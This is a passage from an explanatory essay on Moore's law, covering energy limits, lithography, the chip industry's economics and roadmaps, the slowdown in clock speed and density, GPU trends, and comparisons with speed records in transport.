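| Logic gate in a modern processor | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One transistor channel, forecast for 2037 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 115 |

The rows do not all measure the same quantity, so a modern logic gate can appear to use more energy than one from the 1990s. Bokor's estimate for working computers, about a million times the limit, falls within the modern range.

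In the early 1970s, the energy a transistor used per operation could be halved about 28 times before reaching Landauer's limit. One generation of Dennard scaling with s = 1.4 divides that energy by 2.8, which is about one and a half halvings, so in principle there was room for about 19 generations.

Ordinary chips cannot use all of that room. If a bit were stored with barely the minimum energy, heat would often jostle the electrons enough to flip it, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times more. Today's circuits also store each bit as charge on a capacitor and waste most of the energy when they discharge it. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that erasing ordinary memory cells took more energy than Landauer's limit, however slowly the researchers did it.

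Wires are a bigger obstacle because their capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as they get thinner. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is about 200 million times Landauer's limit and more than half the energy needed to switch that 5-micrometre transistor. Ho and colleagues estimated that, allowing for wires, leakage and reliability, conventional processors could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than those of 2023. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so computers built from reversible operations could in theory go below it. Frank and Lewis recommend developing such computers but list many unsolved engineering problems.

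### Printing every transistor at once

Small transistors are cheap because manufacturers make them a wafer at a time rather than individually. They do this with photolithography, a form of printing with light.

A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The light changes the coating where it lands, and a chemical then washes part of the coating away. The manufacturer can etch the areas this uncovers, add impurity atoms to them or cover them with metal. Repeating the process with other masks builds up the transistors and the wires that connect them.

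The light forms every feature at once, so a mask with a million transistors needs no more exposures than a mask with a thousand. Feynman saw this advantage in 1959. He first imagined writing tiny letters line by line with an ion beam, but thought that might be very slow, so he proposed sending the ions through a screen with letter-shaped holes to form a whole text at once.

Finer printing added some work. Moore recalled that the number of masks for a chip rose from 5 to 25, but the number of transistors grew far more. In 1995 he said that production machines handled about as many wafers per hour as in 1968, although the wafers had grown from two inches across to eight, giving them 16 times the area. Features had halved in size about every six years, which over 27 years makes room for about 500 times as many components in the same area. A machine could therefore process roughly 8,000 times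 as many components per hour, though it cost far more.

For decades, manufacturers kept the cost of a given area of finished silicon about the same. According to IEEE Spectrum, Moore put it at a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre. Fitting s² times as many transistors into the same area therefore divides the cost of each one by s². With s = 1.4, the cost of a transistor halves in each generation, and after five generations it is a thirty-second of what it was.

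The only other industry Moore found remotely comparable was printing. He guessed that carving a character into stone had once cost the equivalent of a few dollars, while a character in a newspaper in 1995 cost about as much as a transistor in a memory chip. Printers also gained from producing a whole page in one impression. But unlike transistors, letters have to be large enough for people to read, which limited how far printers could shrink them.

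## What kept the doubling going for half a century?

Smaller transistors were better and cheaper, but each generation needed new machines, new factories and often new materials. Companies paid for these because they expected to sell many more transistors whenever the price fell, and for half a century they did.

### Cheaper transistors, higher revenue

According to Moore's 2003 talk, the chip industry's revenue had grown 80-fold over the previous 35 years, while the number of transistors shipped each year had grown about 300-million-fold. The average price of a transistor had therefore fallen several-million-fold, but customers bought so many more that they spent more in total.

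Economists call demand elastic when the quantity sold rises by a larger factor than the price falls. Revenue is price times quantity, so Moore's two growth figures imply that the price fell by a factor of 300 million / 80, or 3.75 million. A rough estimate of the elasticity is then

ln(300,000,000) / ln(3,750,000) = 19.5 / 15.1 = 1.29

On average, each time the price halved, sales rose 2.4-fold and revenue rose by 22%. The estimate is based on the assumption that lower prices caused all the growth in sales, but incomes and populations were growing too, so the true elasticity was probably somewhat lower. At an elasticity of 1, the industry's revenue would have been no higher in 2003 than in 1968.

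Industry leaders foresaw the technology better than the demand. Moore recalled a panel of executives at a conference in New York in 1964. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a wafer, which Moore thought ridiculous, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to produce 750 million gates a year within about a decade. Together, the forecasts meant that the industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Knowles turned out to be right, and Hogan was roughly right after allowing for inflation and larger wafers. Haggerty's figure, which Moore had thought perceptive, was far too low.

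At first the manufacturers had to create the demand themselves. One aerospace company told Fairchild that it used 16 different flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) and had an expert on each, so it had no use for a standard one. Robert Noyce responded by selling a complete circuit for less than the customer would pay for the separate parts, according to Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*. The price was also below Fairchild's cost of making the circuit.

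Price cuts remained the industry's usual response to trouble. In his 1997 interview with Gibbs, Moore said that the price of memory chips had fallen 80% in a year. Manufacturers kept their factories running anyway, because most of their costs were fixed, and waited for computer makers to put more memory into each machine.

Software used up much of the new capacity. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, cites counts by Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft. Microsoft's Basic programming language grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later, and its word processor, Word, grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about 2 million. Myhrvold said software had grown faster than Moore's law, and that this was why people bought faster processors. His counts imply that Basic doubled about every three years and Word about every two, so software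 roughly kept pace at best. But customers who wanted the new versions still needed new computers.

### A published schedule

Chip makers buy most of their machines and materials from other companies. According to the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), much of the industry's future technology would come from these suppliers. Relying on them makes timing difficult. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use without equally precise masks, light-sensitive coatings and inspection equipment, and the companies that make these have to start work years before anyone needs them.

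The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, dealt with this by publishing a roadmap, first in 1992 and then in new editions in 1994 and 1997. The motive was partly political. An organiser interviewed in SST's *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap* recalled three people going to the US government, each with a separate programme to save the industry, and said the industry needed to speak with one voice.

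*Introduction to technology roadmapping* describes how companies agreed on performance targets, the milestones and alternative technologies for reaching them, and a common path for research. They also looked for gaps. According to the forecasting firm TFI, the working groups identified five potential "show stoppers", problems that could slow or halt progress if nobody solved them. Schaller notes that the 1994 edition covered the period to 2010 and that its central assumption was that Moore's law would continue. The roadmap became international in the late 1990s.

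The roadmap called for a new process generation, with twice the density, every three years, but manufacturers then began introducing one every two years. Over twelve years, a three-year cycle increases density 16-fold and a two-year cycle 64-fold. Moore explained the faster pace by comparing chip making to selling land. A company one generation behind fits only half as many transistors onto the same area of silicon, so each transistor costs it twice as much. Its chips are also slower, and the newest chips earn the highest profits. Once every company knew the roadmap's schedule, each tried to beat it.

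Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and so did Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum. Carver Mead, who named the law, thought it was really about belief. In remarks that Schaller quotes, he said Moore's observation gave engineers permission to believe progress would continue, and that people put effort into what they believe is possible.

Moore's own mistaken predictions lend this some support. He once thought features could not get smaller than about 1 micrometre, roughly two wavelengths of visible light, and later put the limit at a quarter of a micrometre. By 2003 the industry was mass-producing chips with 90-nanometre technology, and engineers were printing 50-nanometre lines with 193-nanometre light. If companies had planned around those limits, they might have stopped investing too early. A schedule that assumed further progress gave them a reason to keep looking for a way round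 each limit.

But the prophecy cannot have started the trend, which was six years old when Moore wrote his article and more than thirty when the first roadmap appeared. The best evidence that the schedule mattered is the switch from three-year to two-year generations, but the switch came as personal computer sales were booming, which gave companies another reason to hurry.

The industry also missed some of its targets. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light at a wavelength of about 13 nanometres, was due in 2004 but reached volume production only around 2019. Density kept rising in the meantime because manufacturers split the finest patterns between two or more exposures. In 2006 Moore expected the next wafers to be 450 millimetres across, but manufacturers abandoned that plan, and 300 millimetres is still the largest size in volume production.

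A shared target helps only if engineers can find a way to reach it and customers will pay for the result. Chip makers met both conditions for decades, because shrinking a transistor improved nearly everything about it and customers spent more on chips in total as prices fell. If aircraft makers had agreed in 1960 to double the speed of airliners every two years, they would have failed, because by 1970 their aircraft would have had to fly at about 19,000 miles per hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

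### More researchers for each doubling

Moore told Gibbs that work engineers used to do fairly casually now took teams of PhDs. Intel was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research and development in 1997, and Moore estimated that the whole industry was spending $20 to $30 billion.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this increase in effort. Their model is

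k = α·S

where k is the growth rate of transistor density, S is the effective number of researchers and α is research productivity. Doubling every two years means that k stays at about 0.35. If S rises while k stays the same, α must have fallen by the same factor. To estimate S, the economists divided companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

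"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. To keep density growing at the same rate, the number of researchers had to double about once a decade for a little more than forty years.

The result depends on which companies are included. A reanalysis on the blog Nintil found that Intel spent far more than any other company in the sample. Intel's research spending grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. But between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on one speed test, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. Perhaps Intel had become worse at research, rather than ideas in general becoming harder to find. The sample also included companies such as Broadcom that were not competing to make the densest chips.

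Nintil therefore repeated the calculation with only the makers of production equipment and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for AMD and others. These companies' research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Wages roughly doubled, so the effective number of researchers rose about eightfold. It doubled every six or seven years, even faster than in the original study, though some of the increase came from TSMC growing much larger. Adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages made little difference.

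Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, in which case twice as many people achieve less than twice as much. Nintil notes that Bloom and colleagues allowed for this and still found that productivity fell, though by less.

A deeper objection is that the formula assumes a team of constant size should produce a constant percentage improvement. By this measure, going from 2,300 transistors to 4,600 is as much progress as going from 168 billion to 336 billion. If a fixed team added the same number of transistors to a chip every year, the formula would show its productivity falling. Nintil quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that people should expect exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress in any science. This is a good reason not to conclude that researchers have become less able or science less healthy, but it does not affect the finding that the doubling required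 ever more research.

Others think transistor density is too narrow a measure of what the researchers achieved. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, argues that innovation has moved towards stacking circuits in three dimensions, packaging chips closer together and speeding up the connections between them. Measuring research productivity by density alone ignores these improvements and so exaggerates the fall in productivity. Nintil's narrower sample only partly resolves this problem, because it leaves out companies that design chips but still includes manufacturers, which also work on stacking and packaging.

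### Machines, factories and the world economy

When Moore and Noyce founded Intel in 1968, a typical production machine cost about $12,000. In his 1995 talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years, a thousandfold rise in under thirty years, or a doubling about every three years. Over much the same period, the number of components a machine could process per hour rose about 8,000-fold, so the machine's cost per component still fell by a factor of about eight.

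According to IEEE Spectrum, lithography machines became 100 times as expensive in the 35 years to 2015, but they also printed wafers 100 times as fast. Over roughly the same period, manufacturers raised the share of working chips from about 20% to between 80 and 90%.

Even so, a company had to find the money before it could benefit. The $3 million that launched Intel would have bought 250 machines in 1968. By 2015 it would not have paid for buying and installing one, as Moore remarked in an interview cited by Electronic Design's *SEMI recognizes equipment and materials makers' role in Moore's Law* (2015). EUV machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, cost well over $100 million each. The newest model cost about $380 million in 2024, more than 30,000 times the price of a typical machine in 1968, while consumer prices in the United States rose about ninefold over those years.

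The cost of factories rose in the same way. In 1995 the plants under construction cost over $2 billion, and Moore expected work on the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998. Kressel puts the cost of a state-of-the-art factory at more than $10 billion, in an essay that describes 5-nanometre chips as the most advanced. Manufacturers have since introduced two further generations.

Moore worried more about these costs than about most technical problems, because the costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue. He also calculated that revenue could not keep growing at its existing rate. Chip sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. At that rate of growth, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. Moore said he would be surprised if the industry's share went much above 1%. Since revenue growth had to slow, he expected the pace of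 progress to depend increasingly on what companies could afford.

Chip manufacturing rose from about 0.09% of US output in 1965 to almost 1% in 2000, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The industry's worldwide growth did slow, as Moore had predicted. Chip sales in 2024 were about $630 billion, or around 0.6% of world output, compared with nearly 10% on his extrapolation.

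Transistor counts still kept doubling, partly because fewer companies were paying for each new generation. Kressel names only six manufacturers able to make advanced chips in volume and describes ASML as having a near monopoly in advanced lithography. A company that sells to most of the market can spread the cost of a factory or a new machine over many more chips. This saving is limited because the number of companies cannot shrink indefinitely.

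### Computing before the chip

Computing was getting cheaper long before anyone made a chip. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. It compares them with a person working by hand, who could add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

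Calculating machines were only modestly faster than people at first. In a 1909 test by the calculator company Burroughs, a clerk added columns of figures six times as fast with one of its machines as without. Just before the Second World War, the best machines were still only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

The trend changed in about 1944. Nordhaus estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell in each period. His rates are logarithmic, so they correspond to k and give the halving times in the last column.

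| Period | Main technologies | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand calculation, mechanical and electromechanical machines, relays | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, early microprocessors | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | Microprocessors | 22% | 3.2 years |
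| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 61% | 1.1 years |

The figure for the years before 1945 is too small to distinguish from no change. Using another method, Nordhaus estimated that cost fell by 1 to 4% a year from the era of hand calculation to the 1930s. Both estimates are far smaller than those for later years.

The exponential fall in the cost of computing therefore began about twenty years before Moore's article and sixteen years before Fairchild made its first planar integrated circuit. Moore's law in the strict sense could begin only with the chip, but the cost of computing was already halving in less than two years with vacuum tubes and individual transistors. The exponential trend spans a series of technologies, of which chips are only the latest.

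The rate of progress varied widely between 1945 and 2006, which a single straight line would hide. Progress was three times as fast after 1985 as in the decade before, and Nordhaus could not explain a slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

Comparisons over such a long period also depend on linking different tests, from simple addition to modern software. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Its measured speed was 470 billion times that of a person, while the linked index gave 410 billion, so the index was still fairly close, at least for arithmetic.

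Before 1945, computing became only slightly cheaper even when demand grew quickly. Manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, with little effect on the cost of computing. A mechanical calculator has to move wheels and levers, and a relay has to move a metal contact, whereas a vacuum tube or a transistor switches a current without moving any solid parts. This difference is probably why a growing market lowered costs so much more after the change to electronics.

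Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, using prices and test results for newer processors. They found that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly when they included graphics processors and cloud services, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

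## Is Moore's law still holding?

The answer depends on which trend "Moore's law" refers to. People have used the name for the number of transistors per chip, their density, their falling cost, the clock speed of processors and the energy efficiency of computing. Until about 2004 all of these improved together, so the distinction seldom mattered. Since then, clock speeds have barely risen, and density and energy efficiency have improved more slowly. The largest processors still gain transistors at nearly the old rate, but mainly because manufacturers now join several dies in one package. People in the industry disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper.

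Experts disagree about whether Moore's law still holds. Charles Leiserson of MIT said in 2016 that it was over, according to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it dead in 2022, and Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said a few days later that it was not. In 2023 Gelsinger put the doubling time at closer to three years.

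### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps the processor takes each second. Clock frequencies rose about 3,000-fold in the last quarter of the twentieth century, then hit a limit at around 4 gigahertz, or 4 billion steps per second. According to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of this limit.

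The cause was leakage, which Dennard's group had accepted as a side effect in 1974. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold some current still flows, and at room temperature it falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops. Lowering the threshold from 300 to 180 millivolts can therefore increase the leakage in every transistor on the chip by a factor of up to 100.

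Dennard's rules require the supply voltage to fall with every generation. In *The Future of Computing Performance*, a set of slides on a US National Research Council report, Fuller and Hill (2011) concluded that it could not fall much below 0.8 or 0.9 volts. They put the lowest workable threshold voltage at 200 to 300 millivolts, and the supply voltage has to be at least three times the threshold for fast switching.

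The effect on heat follows from the formula for the power that switching uses:

power per unit area = N·C·V²·f

Here N is the number of transistors per unit area, C is the capacitance of each, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The table shows how each term changes when engineers shrink transistors by a factor of s = 1.4.

| Change per generation | N | C | V² | f | Power per unit area |
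|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | s² | 1/s | 1/s² | s | 1 |
| Fixed voltage, faster clock | s² | 1/s | 1 | s | s², or 2 |
| Fixed voltage, same clock | s² | 1/s | 1 | 1 | s, or 1.4 |

Once the voltage stopped falling, raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat from each square centimetre every generation, a 32-fold increase after five. Manufacturers had earlier been able to keep the voltage at 5 volts for fifteen years because their chips gave off little heat, but by 2004 they had used up that margin. Even at a constant clock speed, heat rises by 40% per generation, so designers also had to leave more of the chip idle at any moment.

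If clock speeds had kept doubling at their earlier rate after 2004, processors in 2026 would run at more than 4,000 gigahertz. *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (2025) puts the overclocking record at 9.12 gigahertz, reached in March 2024 by enthusiasts who ran a chip well beyond its rated speed. That is little more than one doubling since 2004.

Computing has therefore also reached a plateau, on the measure most like a vehicle's speed. Hill drew this parallel in comments on the slides. He asked what the industry would do when adding more processors also stopped helping, and noted that Boeing still provides value although aeroplanes no longer get faster.

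### More cores and specialised chips

Designers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Under Pollack's rule, a core with four times as many transistors is only twice as fast, while four separate cores can do four times the work. The cores can also run more slowly, which saves power. The world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, used chips with 304 cores running at 1.55 gigahertz, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks such machines. The central processors in the next three machines ran at 1.8 to 2.4 gigahertz, slower than many desktop computers of 2004.

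Extra cores help only if a program's work can be divided between them. If a share p of the work can be divided evenly between n cores, and the rest has to run in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that cannot be divided among cores limits how much faster the program can run. When 90% of the work is divisible, 304 cores make the program 9.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Before 2004, existing programs ran faster on each new processor without changes. Fuller and Hill warned that this had ended, because most existing software was written as a single sequence of steps. Programmers now had to find operations that could run independently and keep the cores from waiting for one another.

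Another response was to build chips for one kind of work. Graphics processors, or GPUs, have many simple cores that perform the same operation on different data, which also suits AI. Nvidia has included circuits called Tensor Cores in its GPUs since 2017. The first version could multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers and add a third in every clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

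*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the theoretical maximum performance of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Real programs may not reach that maximum.

| Property | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit calculations per second | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit calculations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
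| Rate of data transfer to and from memory | 3.41 years |

Arithmetic with fewer bits is less precise, but AI models tolerate low precision. Nvidia's GPUs improved faster than Moore's law on 16-bit arithmetic, though part of that improvement came from making each calculation less precise. The GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Newer chips can also calculate with 8 or even 4 bits, but designers cannot keep halving the number of bits for long. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs has fallen since 2022.

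Neil Thompson sees specialised chips as a threat to the cycle that paid for Moore's law. In MIT CSAIL's *Adapting to the Slowing Rate of Technological Improvement*, he explains that sales of general-purpose chips used to fund the next improvement, which benefited every user. As those improvements become more expensive, customers whose work suits specialised chips switch to them, and their spending no longer funds improvements for everyone else.

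### Energy per operation

Dennard scaling divided the energy of each switching operation by s³, or about 2.8, per generation. With the voltage fixed, only the capacitance falls, so the energy is divided by just 1.4. For two-year generations, the energy then takes four years to halve instead of 16 months.

Actual progress has fallen in between. *Computing Scaling Laws* reports that the number of computations per joule doubles about every 2.6 years, and attributes much of the continuing improvement to better chip and system design. Specialised chips have done better on the work they suit. For the best Nvidia GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per watt doubled every 1.57 years, while the rate of data transfer per watt doubled every 3.9 years.

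These chips also became faster by using more power. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU, from 2007, was rated at 171 watts, and the B300, from 2025, is rated at 1,100 watts. Faster supercomputers are not always more efficient. LineShine performs 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second on 42 megawatts, or 19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per calculation. The second-fastest machine, El Capitan in the United States, uses 16 picojoules per calculation, according to TOP500 figures.

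### Transistors per chip

Between Intel's first microprocessor and Nvidia's Rubin, transistor counts doubled every 2.03 years on average, but a 55-year average could hide a recent slowdown. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, has looked for one with colleagues at MIT, using a new database of processors. In *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026), he plotted the average number of transistors on central processors for each year from 1975 to 2025. The fitted line rises more slowly than a doubling every two years. Koomey concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" but did not state the fitted doubling time. The team planned to release the database in November 2026.

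Koomey averaged each year's central processors, whereas the comparison with Rubin uses a chip close to the record. Such chips have kept up by using more silicon. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on one die, and Rubin has 336 billion on two. The transistor count therefore doubled every 1.9 years per package, but only every 3.7 years per die.

Nvidia changed to two dies because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, about 26 by 33 millimetres, and its dies had nearly reached that size. Moore had suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller circuits, packaged separately and connected. Smaller dies do have better yields. But joining two dies of the same kind doubles the transistors by doubling the silicon, which does not make each transistor cheaper, and doubling the number again in this way would take four dies, then eight.

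The extreme version of this approach is to use a whole wafer as one chip, as the American company Cerebras does with its WSE-3. The WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors, according to PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025). That is about twelve times as many as Rubin, but the total is a poor measure of how small or cheap transistors have become.

### Density

Process generations still have names like "2-nanometre", although nothing on such a chip is 2 nanometres across. The size of a standard cell is a better guide to density. Standard cells are the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble logic circuits, and their width depends mainly on the spacing between neighbouring gates.

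imec, a research centre in Belgium that develops chip technology with the main manufacturers, published a new roadmap in May 2026. The dimensions in the table come from *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). Multiplying the gate spacing by the cell height gives an area, and the density is proportional to one divided by that area. Only N2, the 2-nanometre generation, is in production.

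| Generation | Date | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density (N2 = 1) | If density doubled every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 | 2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 | 23 to 32 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 | 64 |

On these targets, the next generation will fit about 22% more logic into the same area, and density will take seven years to double. Industry sources cited by Kressel expected it to take ten. Memory is doing worse than logic. Mujtaba reports in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* that the memory cells built into processors had stopped shrinking by the 3-nanometre generation of 2023.

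### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor used to halve with each generation because density doubled while a given area of finished silicon cost about the same. If density rises by just 22%, transistors get cheaper only if the cost of that area rises by less than 22%. Each new generation needs more expensive machines and often more processing steps, so a lower cost per transistor is no longer certain.

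Kressel says that the production cost per transistor has started to rise, and that the most advanced chips now make economic sense only for products that need the highest performance and sell in large numbers. Wong, Koch and Chiang make a weaker claim in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (2026), writing that improvements in chip cost "have slowed to a crawl". Outsiders cannot easily check these claims because manufacturers keep their costs and yields confidential.

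Older technology can also get cheaper while the newest gets more expensive. Kressel writes that a chip with a billion transistors costs less than $3, or under three billionths of a dollar per transistor. Moore's average for 2003 was 200 billionths of a dollar, about 67 times as much. If Kressel's price dates from around 2021, the cost halved about every three years, compared with every 19 months before 2003. This is a rough estimate, since it compares one chip with an industry average, but it suggests that transistors kept getting cheaper, but more slowly than before.

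Moore originally argued that the chip with the lowest cost per component would hold more components each year. If the newest generation no longer offers the cheapest transistors, that argument fails even while transistor counts keep rising. Companies then have a reason to use the newest process only where they need it and to make the other dies in a package with older processes. Mujtaba reports that this has already made the move to each new generation less urgent.

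### Stacked transistors and imec's roadmap

Manufacturers have already changed the shape of the transistor to reduce leakage. From about the 14-nanometre generation, the silicon channel that carries the current was a vertical fin with the gate around three of its sides. In N2, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate, which can therefore shut off the current more completely.

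On imec's roadmap, the spacing between gates stays at about 42 nanometres from 2030 until the mid-2030s, so most of the increase in density has to come from making cells shorter. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other. imec expects the first CFETs in the A7 generation, in the early 2030s, and Mujtaba puts the gain in density at 60 to 80%. Manufacturers can make this change only once, and further gains would need more layers or smaller parts.

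imec also plans to stack whole layers of circuitry, with each made by the process that suits it. The densest logic would use the newest process, while memory and power control would use others. Placing memory directly beside or beneath the logic would help with data transfer, which has improved much more slowly than arithmetic.

After about 2040, imec wants to replace the silicon channel, because electrons move much less easily in very thin silicon and the transistor carries too little current. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* proposes materials that form crystal layers only about 0.7 nanometres thick, in which electrons should still move fairly freely.

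These technologies are a long way from being products. TrendForce reports that TSMC has demonstrated a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, less than half the number in Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971. Microprocessors made with the ultra-thin materials have about as many transistors as that Intel chip but run at about a hundredth of the speed of comparable silicon, according to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026).

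imec, TSMC and ASML have also made transistors from such materials on a full-sized wafer, and 94% of them worked, as reported by James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer*. That is impressive for a laboratory, but if failures were independent, a circuit that needed 100 of these transistors would work only once in about 500 attempts.

The dates on the roadmap are also uncertain. imec previously expected A3 in about 2035, according to eeNews Europe's *imec adds 2D semiconductor channels to logic scaling roadmap*, but the 2026 version puts it three years later. A separate imec roadmap, described by Mujtaba, gives 2040 as the year when development of A3 should finish, rather than when production should start. Chip makers beat their published schedule in the 1990s, but this one has slipped, and even if they met every target, progress would be much slower than it was then.

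### How much room is left?

Computing is still far from its physical limits. Volkan Gurses argued in MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the trends in computing describe engineered systems and are not laws of nature (summarised in *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending*, 2026). Computing speed is about 35 orders of magnitude below its theoretical limit, but Gurses considered this the gap that engineers are least likely to close. Energy use is closer to its theoretical minimum, at less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit.

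Six orders of magnitude is about 20 halvings, which would take roughly 50 years at 2.6 years each. But Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional processors could become only about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. At the same rate, they would reach that limit in about 20 years. Going further would require a different kind of computer, such as one built from reversible operations, and nobody knows how quickly engineers could develop it.

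Better use of existing hardware offers gains much sooner. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that future improvements will come mainly from software, algorithms and processor design. While hardware was getting faster every year, programmers had little reason to write efficient code, so a lot of software wastes most of the machine's capacity.

Mytton's *What will drive computer performance after Moore's law?* describes a short program that multiplies two large grids of numbers. Rewriting it in C instead of Python, a convenient but slow language, made it 47 times faster. Dividing the work between cores and using the processor's special instructions raised the total speedup to almost 63,000 times. That is about 16 doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law at one doubling every two years.

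Few programs can be sped up that much. This one multiplied grids of numbers, a task that is easy to divide between cores, and the starting version was about as slow as such a program can be. Programmers can make these improvements only once, and each program needs its own, whereas a faster chip used to speed up every program. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes the gains to come as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

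## How much have cars, trains and aircraft improved?

Between 1906 and 1965, the official speed record for aircraft rose from 41 to 3,332 kilometres per hour. In the six decades since, it has risen by another 6%. The records for cars, trains and ships also rose steeply at times, then more slowly or not at all. After speeds levelled off, travel kept getting cheaper, safer and more fuel-efficient, usually by a few per cent a year.

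Record speeds are a poor guide to how fast people travel. A record requires only one successful run by one specially prepared vehicle. *Development of Operational Speed for Major Transport Modes, 1750-2020* defines operational speed as a speed that vehicles can maintain across a whole network, within the legal limits. An average car can reach 120 to 130 km/h, but few motorways allow more than 110. Operational speeds can take decades to catch up with records. In 1955 a French electric locomotive pulled three carriages at 331 km/h and badly damaged the track. Passengers first travelled that fast on ordinary rails in 2008, in China.

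### Records on land

Stephenson's locomotive Rocket reached 48 km/h at trials in England in 1829. A racehorse can sprint at about 70 km/h, but only for a few hundred metres, while a locomotive could keep going as long as its fuel and water lasted. In 1903 an experimental German electric railcar reached 210 km/h, faster than any car or aircraft of the time. The present record for a train on wheels is 574.8 km/h, which a heavily modified French TGV reached in 2007.

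Magnets hold a magnetic levitation (maglev) train above its track, so it doesn't need wheels at high speed. A Japanese maglev train carried people at 603 km/h in 2015. That was still the world record in August 2026, according to *603 km/h auf Schienen* (Hochwarth, 2026), which excludes small test vehicles from its ranking.

One of these is a Chinese maglev vehicle that reached about 800 km/h in November 2025. According to Sputnik's *中国磁浮试验车5.3秒飙至800km/h，半年内3破世界纪录* (2026), the 1,110-kilogram vehicle took 5.3 seconds to reach that speed on a one-kilometre track. Its average acceleration was therefore 4.3 times that of gravity. If it accelerated steadily, it had about 400 metres left in which to stop and had to brake at six times gravity. Sputnik describes it as a research platform, not the prototype of a passenger train.

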